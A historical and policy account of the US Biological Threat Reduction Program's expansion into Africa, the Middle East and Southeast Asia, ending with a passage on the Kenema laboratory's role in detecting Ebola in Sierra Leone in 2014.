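# The US Biological Threat Reduction Program in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia

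## From Soviet weapons sites to a worldwide mandate, 1991 to 2009

The Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP) is a US Defense Department program that helps other governments secure dangerous pathogens and detect disease outbreaks. It began in the 1990s as an effort to dismantle what remained of the Soviet biological weapons complex. From about 2009 it moved into Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, mostly to countries that had never had biological weapons.

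The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which the Pentagon set up in 1998 to counter nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, runs BTRP. The program is the biological part of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), a wider effort that Congress created in 1991 and DTRA took over in 1998. CTR works only in partner countries, meaning those whose governments have agreed to take part. Documents from about 2010 to 2016 call BTRP the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program.

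Biosafety means the practices that prevent accidental infection or release of pathogens, such as handling samples in a sealed cabinet. Biosecurity means the practices that prevent their theft, loss or deliberate misuse, such as locks, inventories and checks on staff. Disease surveillance means detecting, diagnosing and reporting disease in people and animals. Program documents often call it biosurveillance.

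Definitions of biosecurity differ. *Countering Biological Threats*, a 2009 National Research Council report, included detecting and responding to outbreaks. (The Council was the operating arm of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.) Under that broad definition, a better diagnostic laboratory is automatically a security measure, while the narrow definition requires someone to show that it is.

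### The Soviet-era program

In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed, and the Soviet Union began to break up with its nuclear arsenal spread over several republics. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached an amendment to a bill implementing an arms treaty, and Congress passed it that November. The Nunn-Lugar Act let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its 1992 budget on helping the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, store them safely in the meantime and guard against their spread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). The act covered biological weapons without naming them, as part of "nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, and other weapons".

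The biological weapons sites also proved harder to reach. The Soviet program had consisted of three Defense Ministry laboratories and about 18 laboratories and factories under Biopreparat, its non-military branch. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed an agreement meant to confirm that the program had ended. American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites, but talks about the military sites went on for months and ended without a visit, as the National Research Council reported in *Security Context for the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2007).

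Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research worked better than inspections. By 1994 Moscow had stopped funding the weapons laboratories and their staff were going without salaries, which raised fears that some of them would sell what they knew. That year the United States and other governments opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists for civilian research, free of Russian tax. Thousands of Russian life scientists joined its projects on laboratory safety, infectious disease, drugs and diagnostics, according to the National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020).

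The Pentagon's own biological program started in earnest in 1998. It converted three facilities that had produced pathogens and other materials for biological warfare. It provided fences, locks and inventories for pathogen collections whose security budgets had collapsed, and tried to gather scattered strains into a few central repositories. It also became the largest US source of research money for former weapons scientists in the region.

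The program had received about $611 million by the end of fiscal 2008. The usual summary, $800 million in seven countries over 12 years, is slightly off because it includes the fiscal 2009 budget. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the program's manager, as reported by the National Research Council.

| Country | Fiscal years 1997–2008 | Fiscal year 2009 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
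| Georgia | 189.6 | 50.4 | 240.1 |
| Kazakhstan | 122.1 | 31.3 | 153.4 |
| Uzbekistan | 122.4 | 20.8 | 143.2 |
| Russia | 93.3 | 7.6 | 100.8 |
| Azerbaijan | 55.4 | 23.8 | 79.2 |
| Ukraine | 26.0 | 44.4 | 70.4 |
| Armenia | 1.7 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| All seven | 610.5 | 185.0 | 795.6 |

Russia, where the military laboratories were, received about an eighth of the money overall and only 4 percent of it in fiscal 2009. Georgia received nearly a third. By 2009 the conversion of weapons plants was over, and the largest single activity was a disease surveillance network, the Threat Agent Detection and Response system. A local doctor or vet reports a suspicious case, and a regional station investigates and sends samples to a diagnostic laboratory. A central reference laboratory, built to the second-highest of four containment levels, confirms the result and stores the dangerous strains. Electronic reporting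 links the network.

The program's work had therefore changed before it expanded beyond the former Soviet Union. Because a surveillance network does not require a former weapons plant nearby, the United States could offer one to Kenya or Indonesia as easily as to Georgia.

### The legal steps outward

Congress was slow to let the Pentagon spend CTR money outside the former Soviet Union. During debate on the defense bill for fiscal year 2003, the Senate approved a proposal by Lugar to let it spend up to $50 million elsewhere. The House objected, and negotiators dropped the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Globalizing Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes a wider disagreement between those who wanted to keep the focus on Russia, as the largest source of weapons stocks, and those who wanted to turn to states where terrorism and weapons of mass destruction might overlap.

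The House dropped its opposition a year later, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2004, which became law in November 2003, allowed CTR spending outside the former Soviet Union on several conditions. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) lists them. A project had to help resolve a "critical emerging proliferation threat" or serve a long-standing nonproliferation goal, and it had to "be completed in a short period of time". The Pentagon had to be the agency best able to do it, and could supply goods and services but no cash. Total spending could not exceed $50 million a year. The Bush administration first used the authority in mid-2004 to help Albania destroy a stockpile of chemical weapons, the kind of short project the law described.

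The act for fiscal year 2008, which became law in January 2008, removed the $50 million annual cap. In a separate section, Congress called for stronger and wider CTR work and suggested "programs and projects in Asia and the Middle East" as examples. The Pentagon had been free to spend money in those regions since 2003, within the limits just described, although later accounts often credit the 2008 act with authorizing the move there. Besides removing the cap, the act added encouragement and $10 million. Congress did not list Africa among its examples, but the underlying authority covered any country outside the former Soviet Union, including those in Africa.

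The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2008 act also removed the restriction to short-term projects, but the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code still contains that condition, word for word. The difference matters because laboratories and surveillance networks take years to build, which would be hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "a short period of time".

BTRP now has what the National Academies call a "global determination," a legal provision that lets it operate in any country or region without further authorization. Under the 2010 text of the statute, the Secretary of Defense, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, had to "determine" that each project outside the former Soviet Union met the law's conditions. Congress has since rewritten the law, but the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction* still requires a determination for work outside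 the former Soviet states and exempts work inside them. A global determination therefore seems to be a single standing finding that replaces the separate finding for each project. It covers only U.S. authorization, so the partner country must still agree to the work.

### The case for ten countries

The 2008 act also ordered two studies from the National Academies, and both appeared in 2009. One of them, *Global Security Engagement*, dealt with CTR as a whole. It proposed a broader program, "CTR 2.0", that would work with countries around the world, and called on Congress to let the Pentagon accept contributions from other governments. Congress granted that authority in October.

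*Countering Biological Threats* dealt only with BTRP. Its National Research Council committee, led by Adel Mahmoud of Princeton University, recommended that the program start work within five years in at least ten developing countries outside the former Soviet Union. The Pentagon was planning to add three countries for about $180 million, a plan the committee called "an inadequate response to a widespread global threat". At the same cost per country, ten would have cost about $600 million, though the committee noted that the cost depended heavily on how much the program did in each.

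Its reasoning started from the difference between biological warfare and bioterrorism. An army needs large quantities of a refined, stable agent, typically a powder milled fine enough to hang in the air, and few countries can make that. A terrorist who mainly wants to spread fear may need only a small, crude sample. A trained microbiologist could get one from the environment, or from a rural clinic or veterinary station, even if the old Soviet institutes were well guarded.

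The committee then said that many developing countries were vulnerable. Their pathogen collections were scattered and poorly documented, and governments often could not confirm what was causing an outbreak. Ebola, monkeypox, plague and anthrax all occur in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the neighboring Republic of the Congo, but none of the national laboratories there could characterize such pathogens. The committee also reported that in May 2007 someone tried to steal from the pathogen collection of Indonesia's central animal health laboratory. Security systems that the US government had installed stopped the attempt.

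The argument that most shaped the later program was that mostly the same doctors, vets and laboratories deal with an outbreak, whether it is natural or the work of a terrorist. Poor countries cannot afford a separate surveillance system for each, so strengthening the ordinary system serves both purposes. It also gives the partner government a reason to want the program, which a narrow security agenda would not.

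The committee acknowledged that bioterrorism had not so far been a significant threat in the countries it had in mind, and that their governments also had malaria and tuberculosis to deal with. It accepted that the circumstances behind the program in the former Soviet Union were unique, but thought that much of what BTRP had learned there would transfer to other countries. No other developing country combined a past weapons program, a large pool of weapons scientists and a sudden economic collapse; South Africa, with its own dismantled program, came closest. The committee members saw no classified information and made formal visits to only four countries (Morocco, Mexico, Malaysia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Congress had ordered the study, but DTRA, whose program stood to grow, paid for it.

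If people can collect dangerous organisms from nature, securing laboratory collections offers only limited protection, and detecting outbreaks early matters more. But early detection limits the damage from an attack and does little to prevent one. That may still be worth paying for, but it differs from the original purpose of CTR as presented to Congress in 1991, which was to destroy weapons.

The State Department was already spending about $25 million a year on biosecurity in developing countries, according to the National Research Council. The council's committee argued that the Pentagon should also do this work because it had skills other agencies lacked in securing buildings, vetting staff, managing logistics and running projects in difficult places.

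The committee did not want BTRP just to copy the methods it had used in the former Soviet Union. It asked for an independent review of the surveillance network before anyone exported it. It also asked whether the central reference laboratories would have enough work, and whether a poor country could staff one without taking people from its other institutions. Each laboratory cost up to $90 million to build and another $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The committee warned that BTRP could make matters worse, since a trained specialist or a central store of pathogens might become a target.

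### The problem of the uniform

Some former Soviet states had welcomed BTRP for the money and because an American presence helped to balance a Russian one. Countries elsewhere mostly lacked the second motive, and a visible US military role could do harm there. The National Research Council committee cited the Pentagon's new Africa Command, which had announced, without consulting most African governments, that it would put its headquarters on the continent. Those governments received the plan poorly, and civic groups opposed what they saw as a permanent military presence motivated by interest in Africa's resources.

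The committee's solution was for BTRP to work wherever possible with civilian bodies that were already respected in health and agriculture: the World Health Organization, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Bank, the US Agency for International Development, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The committee also wanted BTRP to keep its own presence small outside war zones, have US officials rather than contractors represent it, respond to local initiatives, and drop its plans where a government was clearly not interested.

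Bonnie Jenkins, who coordinated threat reduction programs for the State Department, gave a related warning in *Adapting to the Times*. Partner governments might care more about laboratories and public health than about nonproliferation, she wrote, and talking too much about nonproliferation could reveal their security gaps to terrorists or damage their standing in the region. Playing down nonproliferation is sensible diplomacy, but it also means that the same project could be described one way in Washington and another in the partner country, which is awkward for a military program that depends on trust.

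### The National Strategy of 2009

In December 2009 the Obama administration released its National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats. The National Academies identify three themes in it that are relevant to CTR: it treated natural and deliberate threats together, put more emphasis on working with other countries, and stressed prevention. The following month President Obama told Congress that the initiative would help the country respond faster to "bioterrorism or an infectious disease".

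A Clinton-era directive had already required the Pentagon to improve disease surveillance worldwide, which assigned the task to its medical research units. BTRP had also added avian influenza, swine flu and cholera to its target diseases in the former Soviet states because, as the National Research Council noted, those were the illnesses its partners actually had to deal with. The strategy turned this concession to partner governments into US policy. An outbreak could now count as a biological threat even if nobody was suspected of causing it.

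## First programs in Africa and Asia, 2009 to 2013

BTRP's new partners had dangerous diseases, but most had no weapons plants to dismantle. Anthrax, plague, Rift Valley fever, Ebola and its relative Marburg occur naturally in East Africa, and clinics and veterinary laboratories that diagnose or study them end up with samples in their freezers.

In November 2010 Senator Lugar and Pentagon officials visited research sites in Kenya and Uganda. Kevin Wickel wrote in a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, that one Ugandan site kept anthrax in an unlocked refrigerator and that others in the region had no inventory sheets and no way to monitor who came in. The Pentagon then announced that it would expand its biological work beyond the former Soviet Union for the first time.

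Kenneth Myers, the director of DTRA, saw similar conditions in 2011, according to his testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Proliferation Prevention Programs at the Department of Energy* (2013). The African laboratories he visited had broken windows, rusty locks and poor fencing. In one, he walked into an unlocked room with seven unlocked freezers, whose contents included vials containing several grams of anthrax. Myers said nobody had turned the anthrax into a weapon, but somebody could have used it as a starting point. Lugar and Myers both wanted the program to grow, and what they found is evidence of poor security but not of attempted theft.

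The type of work therefore changed along with the location. Destroying a weapons factory finishes the job, but a veterinary laboratory in a country with anthrax will keep receiving anthrax samples as long as cattle catch the disease. Its security depends on what the staff do every day and on whether someone pays for repairs after the Americans leave.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon dropped "threat reduction" from the program's name for some years because new partners disliked the suggestion that they were a threat.

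### The shift away from Russia

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on June 12, 2012, Madelyn Creedon, the assistant secretary of defense who set policy for CTR, said that BTRP had recently turned from the former Soviet Union to areas of emerging biological threat, such as Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa (*Statement of Ms. Madelyn R. Creedon*, 2012). She argued that the United States could not ignore places where terrorists might find poorly guarded or naturally occurring pathogens, because travelers from everywhere reach the country every day. By then BTRP made up more than half of the Pentagon's budget request for CTR.

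She was more cautious in her spoken answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Proliferation Prevention Programs* (2012). She said the Pentagon was only beginning to shift the biological program to Africa and the Middle East, and its largest projects were probably still those in Kazakhstan and Ukraine. By April 2013, BTRP had 61 projects in 19 countries, and CTR as a whole was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

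Meanwhile, the "umbrella agreement" that had provided the legal basis for CTR's work in Russia since 1992 was due to expire in June 2013. Creedon told the senators that without it "pretty much the work stops", and that early talks on extending it were going well.

The United States offered Russia a draft agreement that kept most of the existing terms. Russia had accepted those terms when it could not afford to secure its own weapons. It could now pay for that work itself, and its officials no longer seemed willing to let American contractors into sensitive military sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials indicated in October 2012 that they would let the agreement lapse, and it expired in June 2013. Some nuclear security work continued under a narrower arrangement that left out the Russian Defense Ministry.

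The lapse affected biological work less than work on missiles and chemical weapons. Russia had never opened several key military biological sites, and the Pentagon had failed to reach agreements with the relevant ministries. Much of the joint research had instead gone through the science center in Moscow, and Russia had announced in August 2010 that it was leaving the center. The Pentagon still planned to spend $2.4 million on biological work in Russia in fiscal 2015. BTRP had started moving into Africa more than two years before the agreement ended, so the lapse did not cause that move.

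### What the program does in a partner country

Work begins with an agreement between the two governments, which Creedon said would reflect the needs of each country. White House staff coordinate the US agencies involved. In the partner country, DTRA staff are part of the embassy team, alongside staff from agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. Some of those agencies had decades of experience in the region, and Myers said that DTRA was trying to learn from it. The National Academies point out that BTRP's projects depend on whether the partner country is interested and sees a need, and on how it is governed.

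Specialists then assess the sites to find out how many collections of dangerous pathogens the country has, how well its laboratories guard them, and whether the buildings meet international standards. They also consider whether to store human and animal samples together or separately.

CTR has usually tried to reduce the number of collections, because each one needs its own locks, records and trustworthy staff, and sometimes a new building. In Nigeria, for example, US and Nigerian officials broke ground on a pathogen store at the National Veterinary Research Institute, according to *Strengthening Biosecurity in Nigeria* by DTRA's Andrea Chaney (2024). But Creedon said that outside the former Soviet Union the program also looked for cheaper and more sustainable ways to store and study pathogens. This was consistent with the National Research Council's concerns about expensive central laboratories.

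Next come physical improvements, such as fences, better locks and waste treatment, and then the means to diagnose disease and report it. The usual design resembles the network in the former Soviet states, with local laboratories linked to a central one, according to Galloway, Petzing and Young (2015), in *Reassessing Biological Threats*. (All three were at the Defense Department when they wrote it.)

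No single design for outbreak surveillance suits every country, as Galloway and colleagues say, because each involves a compromise between catching every outbreak and avoiding false alarms. Counting patients with suspicious symptoms is quick but picks up a lot of ordinary illness. Counting only laboratory-confirmed cases is more reliable but slower, and it misses people who never get a test. A ministry also has to choose between waiting for clinics to report cases and sending staff out to look for them. For fiscal 2014 the Pentagon planned to continue building an outbreak surveillance network in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam.

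According to the National Academies, DTRA put new emphasis on links between universities after 2009 and invited American and partner-country institutions to propose joint research projects. BTRP also works with the Pentagon's medical laboratories overseas; the US Army has had a research unit in Kenya since 1969. The joint projects help establish which pathogens are normally present in an area and how common they are. They also let scientists in the two countries get to know each other before an outbreak starts.

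In the final step, the partner takes over the running costs. Creedon gave the example of a laboratory that CTR had built in Georgia and was handing over to the Georgians, with the CDC keeping a presence there. She wanted the CDC involved in such laboratories "so that CTR isn't the source of the sustainment funding forever".

### Why influenza joined the list

BTRP has a list of the agents it may work on with partners. The list began with pathogens that people had made into weapons or might try to. After 2009 the program's leaders added influenza, which does not obviously fit that description.

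Earlier work on flu in the former Soviet states had been a concession to partners, but according to the National Academies, flu was formally added to the program because a major pandemic would itself affect security. In 2005 the H5N1 strain had spread through poultry, especially in East Asia and the Pacific, and governments feared that it might mutate and cause a pandemic like that of 1918 and 1919, which killed about 40 million people.

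This brought the list into line with the 2009 strategy, so an agent could now be included if an outbreak could do serious damage, which is true of many diseases. Galloway and colleagues describe BTRP as covering agents that no one is known to have tried to weaponize, if they could cause deaths, economic harm or civil disruption.

### Training

Wickel cites five scientists who accidentally caught Rift Valley fever in a Kenyan research laboratory. Preventing accidents like that depends on how people handle samples more than on better locks, and this is one reason training takes up so much of the program.

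BTRP teaches doctors and laboratory staff to diagnose dangerous infections without catching them or letting them escape. In the former Soviet states, it has taught human and animal health workers epidemiology (how to trace the source and spread of a disease), diagnosis and laboratory management. Its courses in "biorisk management" cover both accidents and deliberate misuse. The program also helps laboratories write and adopt standard procedures, so that safe handling does not depend on one person's memory. Its joint research projects include biosafety and biosecurity training, so participants can learn while doing work they care about.

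Scientists can easily defeat a security system they resent, and Wickel warned that security measures could become ineffective if researchers found them burdensome and intrusive. In 2013, Creedon told the Senate Armed Services Committee that gates and guards were not the only solution and that the Pentagon also wanted to strengthen the "culture of security" among life scientists. She said the Pentagon was working with the World Health Organization partly for that reason, since the organization already had the contacts and shared many of the same aims.

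Training by foreign instructors lasts only if local people can take it over. CTR's separate border-security program addresses this by training instructors who then teach their colleagues, and by following up with periodic exercises. During an exercise in 2007, Ukrainian border guards opened an unmarked container of white powder and sniffed it to identify it. By 2013 Ukraine's border service had its own course on inspecting for weapons materials and had hosted guards from Moldova. Creedon hoped for something similar in biology, with the program's current partners later providing advice and resources to other countries.

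BTRP was running about 400 training events a year by 2018, according to program slides published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2018). This count measures the amount of training, not whether participants handled samples more safely a year later or even still worked in the same laboratory. Finding that out would require testing them before and after the course and observing them at work a year later.

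### Kenya and Uganda

By June 2012 the program was improving perimeter fences and security procedures in Kenya and starting joint research on some of the country's most difficult endemic diseases, according to Creedon. One facility had more than 100 unsecured freezers, and BTRP was working out what kind of pathogen store the facility needed. Ten months later she gave the Senate the Pentagon's assessment of its own work, saying that key facilities in East Africa were now secure thanks to the partner countries and to the Defense and State departments.

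DTRA says BTRP has worked with the Kenyan government since 2012 at six human and animal health facilities. One is the Kenya Veterinary Vaccine Production Institute in Nairobi, where the program provided a system for treating liquid waste as part of the institute's first major renovation since 1952. The new design is meant to improve biosafety and biosecurity, and also lets the institute make more vaccine.

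In Uganda the program paid for a $2 million veterinary laboratory at Nakyesasa, in the central district of Wakiso, according to 256 Business News' *US Army hands over $2m lab to limit cattle disease*. By comparison, a central reference laboratory in the former Soviet Union could cost $90 million. Uganda had very little capacity to diagnose or report livestock disease, which was holding back its beef industry. In 2015 and 2016 DTRA also paid contractors to help equip the Uganda Virus Research Institute and the Central Public Health Laboratory and to set up district laboratories, according to *Laboratory Development and Set-Up*, a page by URC, one of the firms involved.

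Both governments got something they wanted from these projects. The program had also moved so far from its origins that a Ugandan farmer would reasonably see the laboratory at Nakyesasa as help with sick cattle.

### Iraq and Jordan

Unlike Kenya or Uganda, Iraq had once had a biological weapons program, and the State Department took the lead in dealing with its former weapons scientists. After the 2003 invasion, the department tried to set up a science center like the one in Moscow, but the center had great difficulty matching scientists to civilian work and eventually closed. In 2009 the department started a new program, which went on to train scientists and improve security at sites with dangerous biological and chemical materials. The United States spent $31 million on its work with scientists in Iraq and Libya between fiscal 2002 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service.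 BTRP's own plans for Iraq were modest, and its proposal for fiscal 2014 included Iraq as one of nine countries where it would secure a total of 12 laboratories.

In Jordan the main concern was Syria's chemical weapons. CTR was spending about $70 million there to stop weapons materials from crossing the Syrian border. Another DTRA program brought together 28 Jordanian civilian and military organizations to revise the national emergency plan, including the response to chemical and biological threats. Myers told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the organizations had never met for that purpose before.

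Neither of the Jordanian projects was part of BTRP. In the Middle East, CTR was mostly trying to contain a stockpile of weapons, which was much closer to what Congress intended in 1991 than supporting a cattle laboratory in Uganda.

### Is disease surveillance threat reduction?

Some members of Congress had doubts about the new direction. According to the Congressional Research Service, their questions included whether the Pentagon was the right body to do this work and whether biological programs were taking money and attention from efforts against other threats. In its report on the defense bill for fiscal 2010, the House Armed Services Committee supported the biological program but told the Pentagon to also keep "a strong focus" on chemical and nuclear weapons. For fiscal 2012, Congress withheld a fifth of BTRP's money until the defense secretary certified that the program was effective.

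Several other US agencies were already helping countries detect disease. Katz, López and colleagues (2010) list them in *U.S. Government engagement in support of global disease surveillance*. The CDC had eight regional centers and supported epidemiology training that covered 29 countries. The US Agency for International Development was looking for new animal diseases in places such as the Congo Basin and Southeast Asia. Another part of the Pentagon had surveillance projects in more than 80 countries. The State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program did almost the same things as BTRP: laboratory safety and security, disease detection, and joint research. Katz and colleagues, who worked for the agencies concerned, admit that partner countries can find all these programs confusing.

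Wickel recommended that the Pentagon make modest repairs to the worst security gaps and spend most of the money on public health, rather than leave that work to health agencies. East African governments had HIV, malaria and poverty to worry about, and would find it hard to give priority to bioterrorism. They would value the public health spending, which would also help against an attack.

The program's defenders mainly argue, as the National Research Council's committee did in 2009, that the same laboratories deal with natural and deliberate outbreaks. They add that earlier research can help show which kind an outbreak is. If scientists know which strains circulate in a district and how many cases to expect in a normal year, they can notice a strain that does not belong there or a sudden jump in drug resistance. Creedon told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon was involved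 because it wanted to protect American troops and their families abroad and to know whether an outbreak was natural or man-made.

This is a good argument for building laboratories but a weaker one for having the Pentagon build them, because a CDC-funded laboratory would detect anthrax just as well. Myers, like the National Research Council, answered that the Pentagon had special skills, and he included much of disease surveillance among them. This answer is persuasive for guarding stored Ebola samples, but less so for teaching epidemiology, which the CDC was already doing.

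Telling an attack from a natural outbreak is also harder than the argument implies. Baseline data can show that an outbreak is unusual, but many unusual outbreaks are natural, and proving that someone caused one takes a criminal investigation as well as laboratory work. Creedon acknowledged part of this when she said that partner countries needed forensic capabilities in addition to surveillance.

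The argument would also justify work in nearly every poor country and on nearly every disease, because almost any clinic that can diagnose an infection could help to detect an attack. Senator Kay Hagan, who chaired the 2012 hearing, asked for two things that would have set a limit, a threat assessment to justify each move into a new region and measurable goals to show whether the program was working.

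## The Global Health Security Agenda and the Ebola epidemic, 2014 to 2016

In February 2014, 29 countries launched the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), an effort to help countries prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two international agencies for agriculture and animal health took part. In March, Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, which grew into the largest on record. The GHSA gave BTRP a civilian framework for its work, and the epidemic tested a laboratory that the program had supported in Sierra Leone.

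### A civilian framework

The GHSA built on the International Health Regulations (IHR), which WHO's members revised in 2005. The regulations legally oblige 196 countries to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks that could become international emergencies. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005) Through Cooperative Bioengagement* (Standley, Sorrell and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 64 countries had declared that they met the minimum requirements by June 2014, after a two-year extension. The others had until June 2016.

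The GHSA is not binding. Its members tried to speed up progress on the IHR by dividing the work into 11 "action packages", each with a target and ways to measure progress. One package covers biosafety and biosecurity, and another covers cooperation between health officials and the police. Membership had grown to 67 countries by 2020.

The agenda also promoted Joint External Evaluations, which are voluntary assessments of how well a country meets the IHR. A government first rates its own laboratories, surveillance and emergency planning, then outside experts visit and give their scores. This is a stricter check than a government's own declaration.

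BTRP is a military program, and this framework made it easier for health ministers wary of the Pentagon to accept its help, because the help was for a legal duty their countries already had. The GHSA also covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together, as US policy had done since 2009. The National Academies credit the Pentagon, including BTRP, with large contributions to the IHR, such as helping partner countries monitor respiratory disease.

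Standley and colleagues note that some organizations that carried out such projects, especially those with a public health mission, still did not like to advertise that their money came from a security program.

### How closely the projects matched

Standley and colleagues at George Washington University examined how well security programs fitted the two health frameworks. They chose four programs that published their aims online: BTRP, the State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program, and a British and a Canadian program. They sorted the programs' work into the three types that BTRP used and compared each type with the requirements of the IHR and the 11 action packages. They then looked at one project of each type.

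| Type of work | Overlap with the IHR | Overlap with the GHSA | Project examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Extensive | Extensive | Kenya's Zoonotic Disease Unit, for diseases that pass between animals and people |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | Partial: laws and diagnostic laboratories, with little on guarding or counting pathogens | Closer: every facility that handles especially dangerous pathogens | Uganda's biosecurity policy and bill |
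| Joint research | None | None | Fellowships for Iraqi scientists at US institutions |

BTRP helped pay for the Kenyan unit and in 2014 started its own fellowships for Iraqi biologists. The State Department funded the Ugandan project.

Even in surveillance, the security programs only partly matched the IHR. They usually paid for work on "priority" pathogens, while the IHR require a country to be able to detect any serious outbreak. The programs also concentrated on preventing and detecting disease. The American ones generally could not fund pure outbreak response, so they described the emergency operations centers they supported in Jordan, Vietnam and Uganda as "preparedness".

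The study compared the programs' stated goals, not their results. Standley and colleagues chose their three projects partly because enough information about them was public, but they found very little on results. All five of them were paid partly through BTRP-funded projects. The gaps they found are therefore more informative than the overlap, which would be expected among programs that had already adopted disease surveillance as a goal.

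### The Lassa laboratory at Kenema

Joint research did not formally fit either framework, but in Sierra Leone it provided the country's only laboratory capable of detecting Ebola. The government hospital in Kenema, in the country's east, specialized in Lassa fever, a severe and often fatal viral disease common in Sierra Leone, Guinea and Liberia. The hospital had a 16-bed Lassa ward and a diagnostic laboratory. From 2006 the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) worked with the laboratory to develop and refine tests.

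The laboratory received 500 to 700 samples a year, but only 30 to 40 percent tested positive for Lassa. Schoepp, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Undiagnosed Acute Viral Febrile Illnesses, Sierra Leone*, tried to find out what was making the other patients ill. They tested blood that the laboratory had received from 253 patients between October 2006 and October 2008, looking for antibodies that the body makes early in an infection. Of the 220 patients tested for Ebola antibodies, 19 had them, although nobody had reported Ebola in Sierra Leone before.

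Antibodies against one virus can also react to a related one, and the researchers had only one sample from each patient, so they could not check whether antibody levels rose during the illness. They called their results "presumptive", but the Army's press release, USAMRIID's *Sierra Leone Samples* (2014), presented the study as proof that Ebola had been in the region since at least 2006. The release also put the share of patients exposed to other emerging diseases at about two-thirds, when the paper's figure was about a quarter.

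The paper came out in mid-2014, when the samples were more than five years old and the epidemic was already under way. Collecting such baseline data was one of the main arguments for BTRP, but these data became public too late to serve as a warning.

Two Pentagon programs helped pay for the study's laboratory work. One was the military's Global Emerging Infections Surveillance and Response System, which worked through USAMRIID. The other was BTRP, which worked through Metabiota, a San Francisco company that had been in Sierra Leone since 2009, according to KQED. Tulane University also had a long-standing research project at the hospital.

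Accounts differ on how much credit BTRP deserves for the Lassa testing system at Kenema. The National Academies describe the system as BTRP's own. But *DoD Scientists Work Globally to Improve Disease Diagnostics*, a Pentagon news article by Pellerin, names the military surveillance system as the project's funder, and USAMRIID lists BTRP only among "other contributors". The project also began before BTRP was working in Africa. BTRP therefore seems to have been one of several backers of a laboratory that belonged to Sierra Leone's government.

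### The first confirmed case

The first known death in the epidemic was in Guinea in December 2013, about three months before anyone identified the disease. On March 22, 2014, the Kenema laboratory began testing samples from suspected cases across Sierra Leone. *Understanding the Emergence of Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* (2015), by Wauquier, Bangura and colleagues, describes what happened next. Several of them worked for Metabiota and had taken part in the response.

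In April a traditional healer in Kpondu, a village near the border, treated patients who had come from Guinea. She died on April 30. On May 24 a health officer in the nearby town of Koindu reported three patients with fever, vomiting and diarrhea, all of whom had attended her funeral. The clinic suspected cholera and sent stool samples to the capital, Freetown. The health officer also contacted Sheik Humarr Khan, the doctor who led the Lassa project at Kenema, and sent him blood samples.

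The first sample reached Kenema on the afternoon of May 25, and the laboratory found Ebola in it that day. It also found the virus in two women who were already patients at the hospital. The next day the ward run by Khan, who died later in the epidemic, sent a team to the border area to trace contacts, isolate suspected cases and train health workers.

### How the test works

The laboratory used RT-PCR, a method that detects a virus's genetic material. Ebola's genes are made of RNA, so technicians extract RNA from the blood and use an enzyme to copy it into DNA. They add short strands of DNA that attach only to a sequence found in Ebola, then heat and cool the mixture repeatedly. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. A fluorescent marker glows as the copies accumulate, and the glow appears sooner if the sample contained more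 virus.

Each run at Kenema had up to 45 cycles. Staff tested every sample twice and included one sample known to contain Ebola's genetic material and one known to contain none.

The same machine can test for Lassa or Ebola, depending on which chemical reagents are used. The laboratory already had the equipment, trained staff and links to local clinics, so the Americans mainly had to supply Ebola reagents to convert it. The reagents came from the Pentagon's Critical Reagents Program, in coordination with USAMRIID. Defense Media Network's *The Ebola Epidemic and DOD's Global Health Engagement* reports that BTRP helped deliver tests and equipment to the affected countries.

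The method is so sensitive that a healthy person can test positive if a trace of an infected patient's sample gets into their tube.

### Why the epidemic kept growing

The virus had been spreading in Sierra Leone for at least four weeks before the laboratory confirmed the first case, and it may have been there much longer. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a later review, describes a woman who traveled from Guinea to Sierra Leone and died of Ebola in January 2014.

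One nurse's case shows how much the virus had already spread. She had cared for patients at Koindu and fell ill on May 18. She set out for Kenema by public transport but was too sick to travel past the town of Daru, where she died on May 24, a day before the first positive test. Three health workers who had treated her there also died. Her burial and the infections at Daru started two new chains of transmission.

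The driver who had taken her to Daru fell ill on May 29, hundreds of kilometers away, and infected two relatives. Local health teams isolated all three, and nobody else caught the disease from them. Early detection could stop a chain of infection when there were few patients and enough staff to follow them up.

The border districts soon had too many patients for that. Frightened families took sick relatives out of the health center by force and kept response teams out of their villages. Within a month of the first confirmed case, Sierra Leone had reported more than 150 infections. Wauquier and colleagues acknowledge that the outbreak kept growing despite timely testing and immediate isolation.

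### Errors in the laboratory

The Kenema laboratory was too small for an epidemic. Metabiota worked in a 700-square-foot room that it shared with Tulane. It tested more than 1,800 samples during the outbreak, at least two and a half times what the laboratory normally received in a year.

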